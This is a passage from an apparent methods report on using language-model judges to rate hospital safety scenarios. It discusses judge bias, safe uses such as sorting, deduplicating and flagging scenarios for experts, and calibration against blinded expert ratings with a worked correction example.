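A judge from another family doesn't solve the whole problem. In Sternlicht and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 did badly even though a Claude model had written the ideas it wrongly preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 made far more mistakes with ideas from GPT-5.4 than with ideas from its own family, the opposite of what self-preference predicts. GPT-5.4's ideas may have been better, but models may also share a preference for model-written prose. Domanti and colleagues' study of shoes and forks showed that added detail alone can raise a model's originality scores.

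### Work that a model can safely do

The evidence supports using models for tasks where a person can easily catch their mistakes, such as sorting scenarios by subject. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-4o mini assign scenarios to the categories of an existing taxonomy, then reviewed the themes among those that fit no category. The hospitals could sort scenarios the same way, sending those about referrals to the clerks and those about software permissions to the engineers.

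Language models can also be used to find duplicate scenarios, as long as a person confirms each match. Baig and colleagues used a model, with human review, to make their set of proposals more varied. They did not measure how many duplicates the model missed, so their work shows only that the approach is practical.

A model can also flag scenarios for experts to read. It might name the step that seems least likely and the safeguard that would stop it, which a receptionist or technician can then check. Scenarios on which two models disagree widely should also be flagged. *TIGER* (2026) trained programs to predict how particular models would rate research ideas, and a program trained on another model's ratings did 8 to 9 points worse than one trained on the target model's own ratings. This offers some support for using models from different families, since they add information that repeated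 runs of one model don't. Sawicki and colleagues' repeated runs had reliabilities of 0.9 to 0.99, but these measure a single judge's consistency rather than agreement between judges.

The flag should only add scenarios to the experts' reading list, never remove them. If the hospitals discarded every scenario that a model rated implausible, nobody would find out that they had discarded the chemotherapy scenario. The organisers also shouldn't use a model's originality scores to decide which generation method won unless they have checked those scores against experts' ratings.

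### Calibrating a language-model judge

The ten hospitals could start with a random sample of 90 scenarios from the workshops and 90 from the model. Experts would rate these without knowing their sources or the language-model judge's scores. Each expert would need about an hour and a half per scale. The language-model judge would come from a different model family than the generator and would get the same definitions, list of known harms and description of the agent as the experts.

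The organisers use 30 scenarios from each method to choose the wording of the instructions, then test that fixed wording on the remaining 60 from each method. Without this separation, they could try 20 wordings and keep the one that happened to match the experts best. If the model compares pairs, the organisers should show it each pair in both orders. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) counts an answer as correct only if it is right both times, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

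Overall agreement isn't enough, because the model may be harsher on one method than on the other. Suppose the average originality scores are:

| | Workshops | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, all 2,000 scenarios | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Language-model judge, test sample | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Experts, test sample | 2.9 | 2.7 |

The language-model judge scored the model's scenarios 0.4 points higher than the workshops'. In the sample, however, it scored the workshops' scenarios 0.5 points lower than the experts did, and the model's 0.1 points higher. Correcting the full lists for these differences gives the workshops 3.0 and the model 2.8, which reverses the result.

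The correction has its own error. If the difference between the experts' score and the language-model judge's score has a standard deviation of 0.6 across scenarios, the workshops' lead of 0.2 has a margin of error of about 0.21, so it could still be due to chance. The experts' scores alone, with a standard deviation of 0.8, would give a margin of about 0.29, so the language-model judge helps here. But if the differences had a standard deviation of 1, the margin would grow to 0.36, and the hospitals would do better to use only the experts' scores.

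When a model is used for flagging, the organisers should count what it would have missed. If the experts find 12 scenarios in the test sample worth acting on, and only nine are in the half that the model ranked highest, experts who read only that half would miss three of the 12. The experts should therefore also read a random selection of the scenarios that the model ranked low.

The organisers need a new sample of expert ratings whenever they change the language-model judge, its instructions or the generation method. Sternlicht and colleagues found that the same wording change helped one model and hurt another, and that a model that looked steadier than another on people's ideas could be less steady on model-written ideas.
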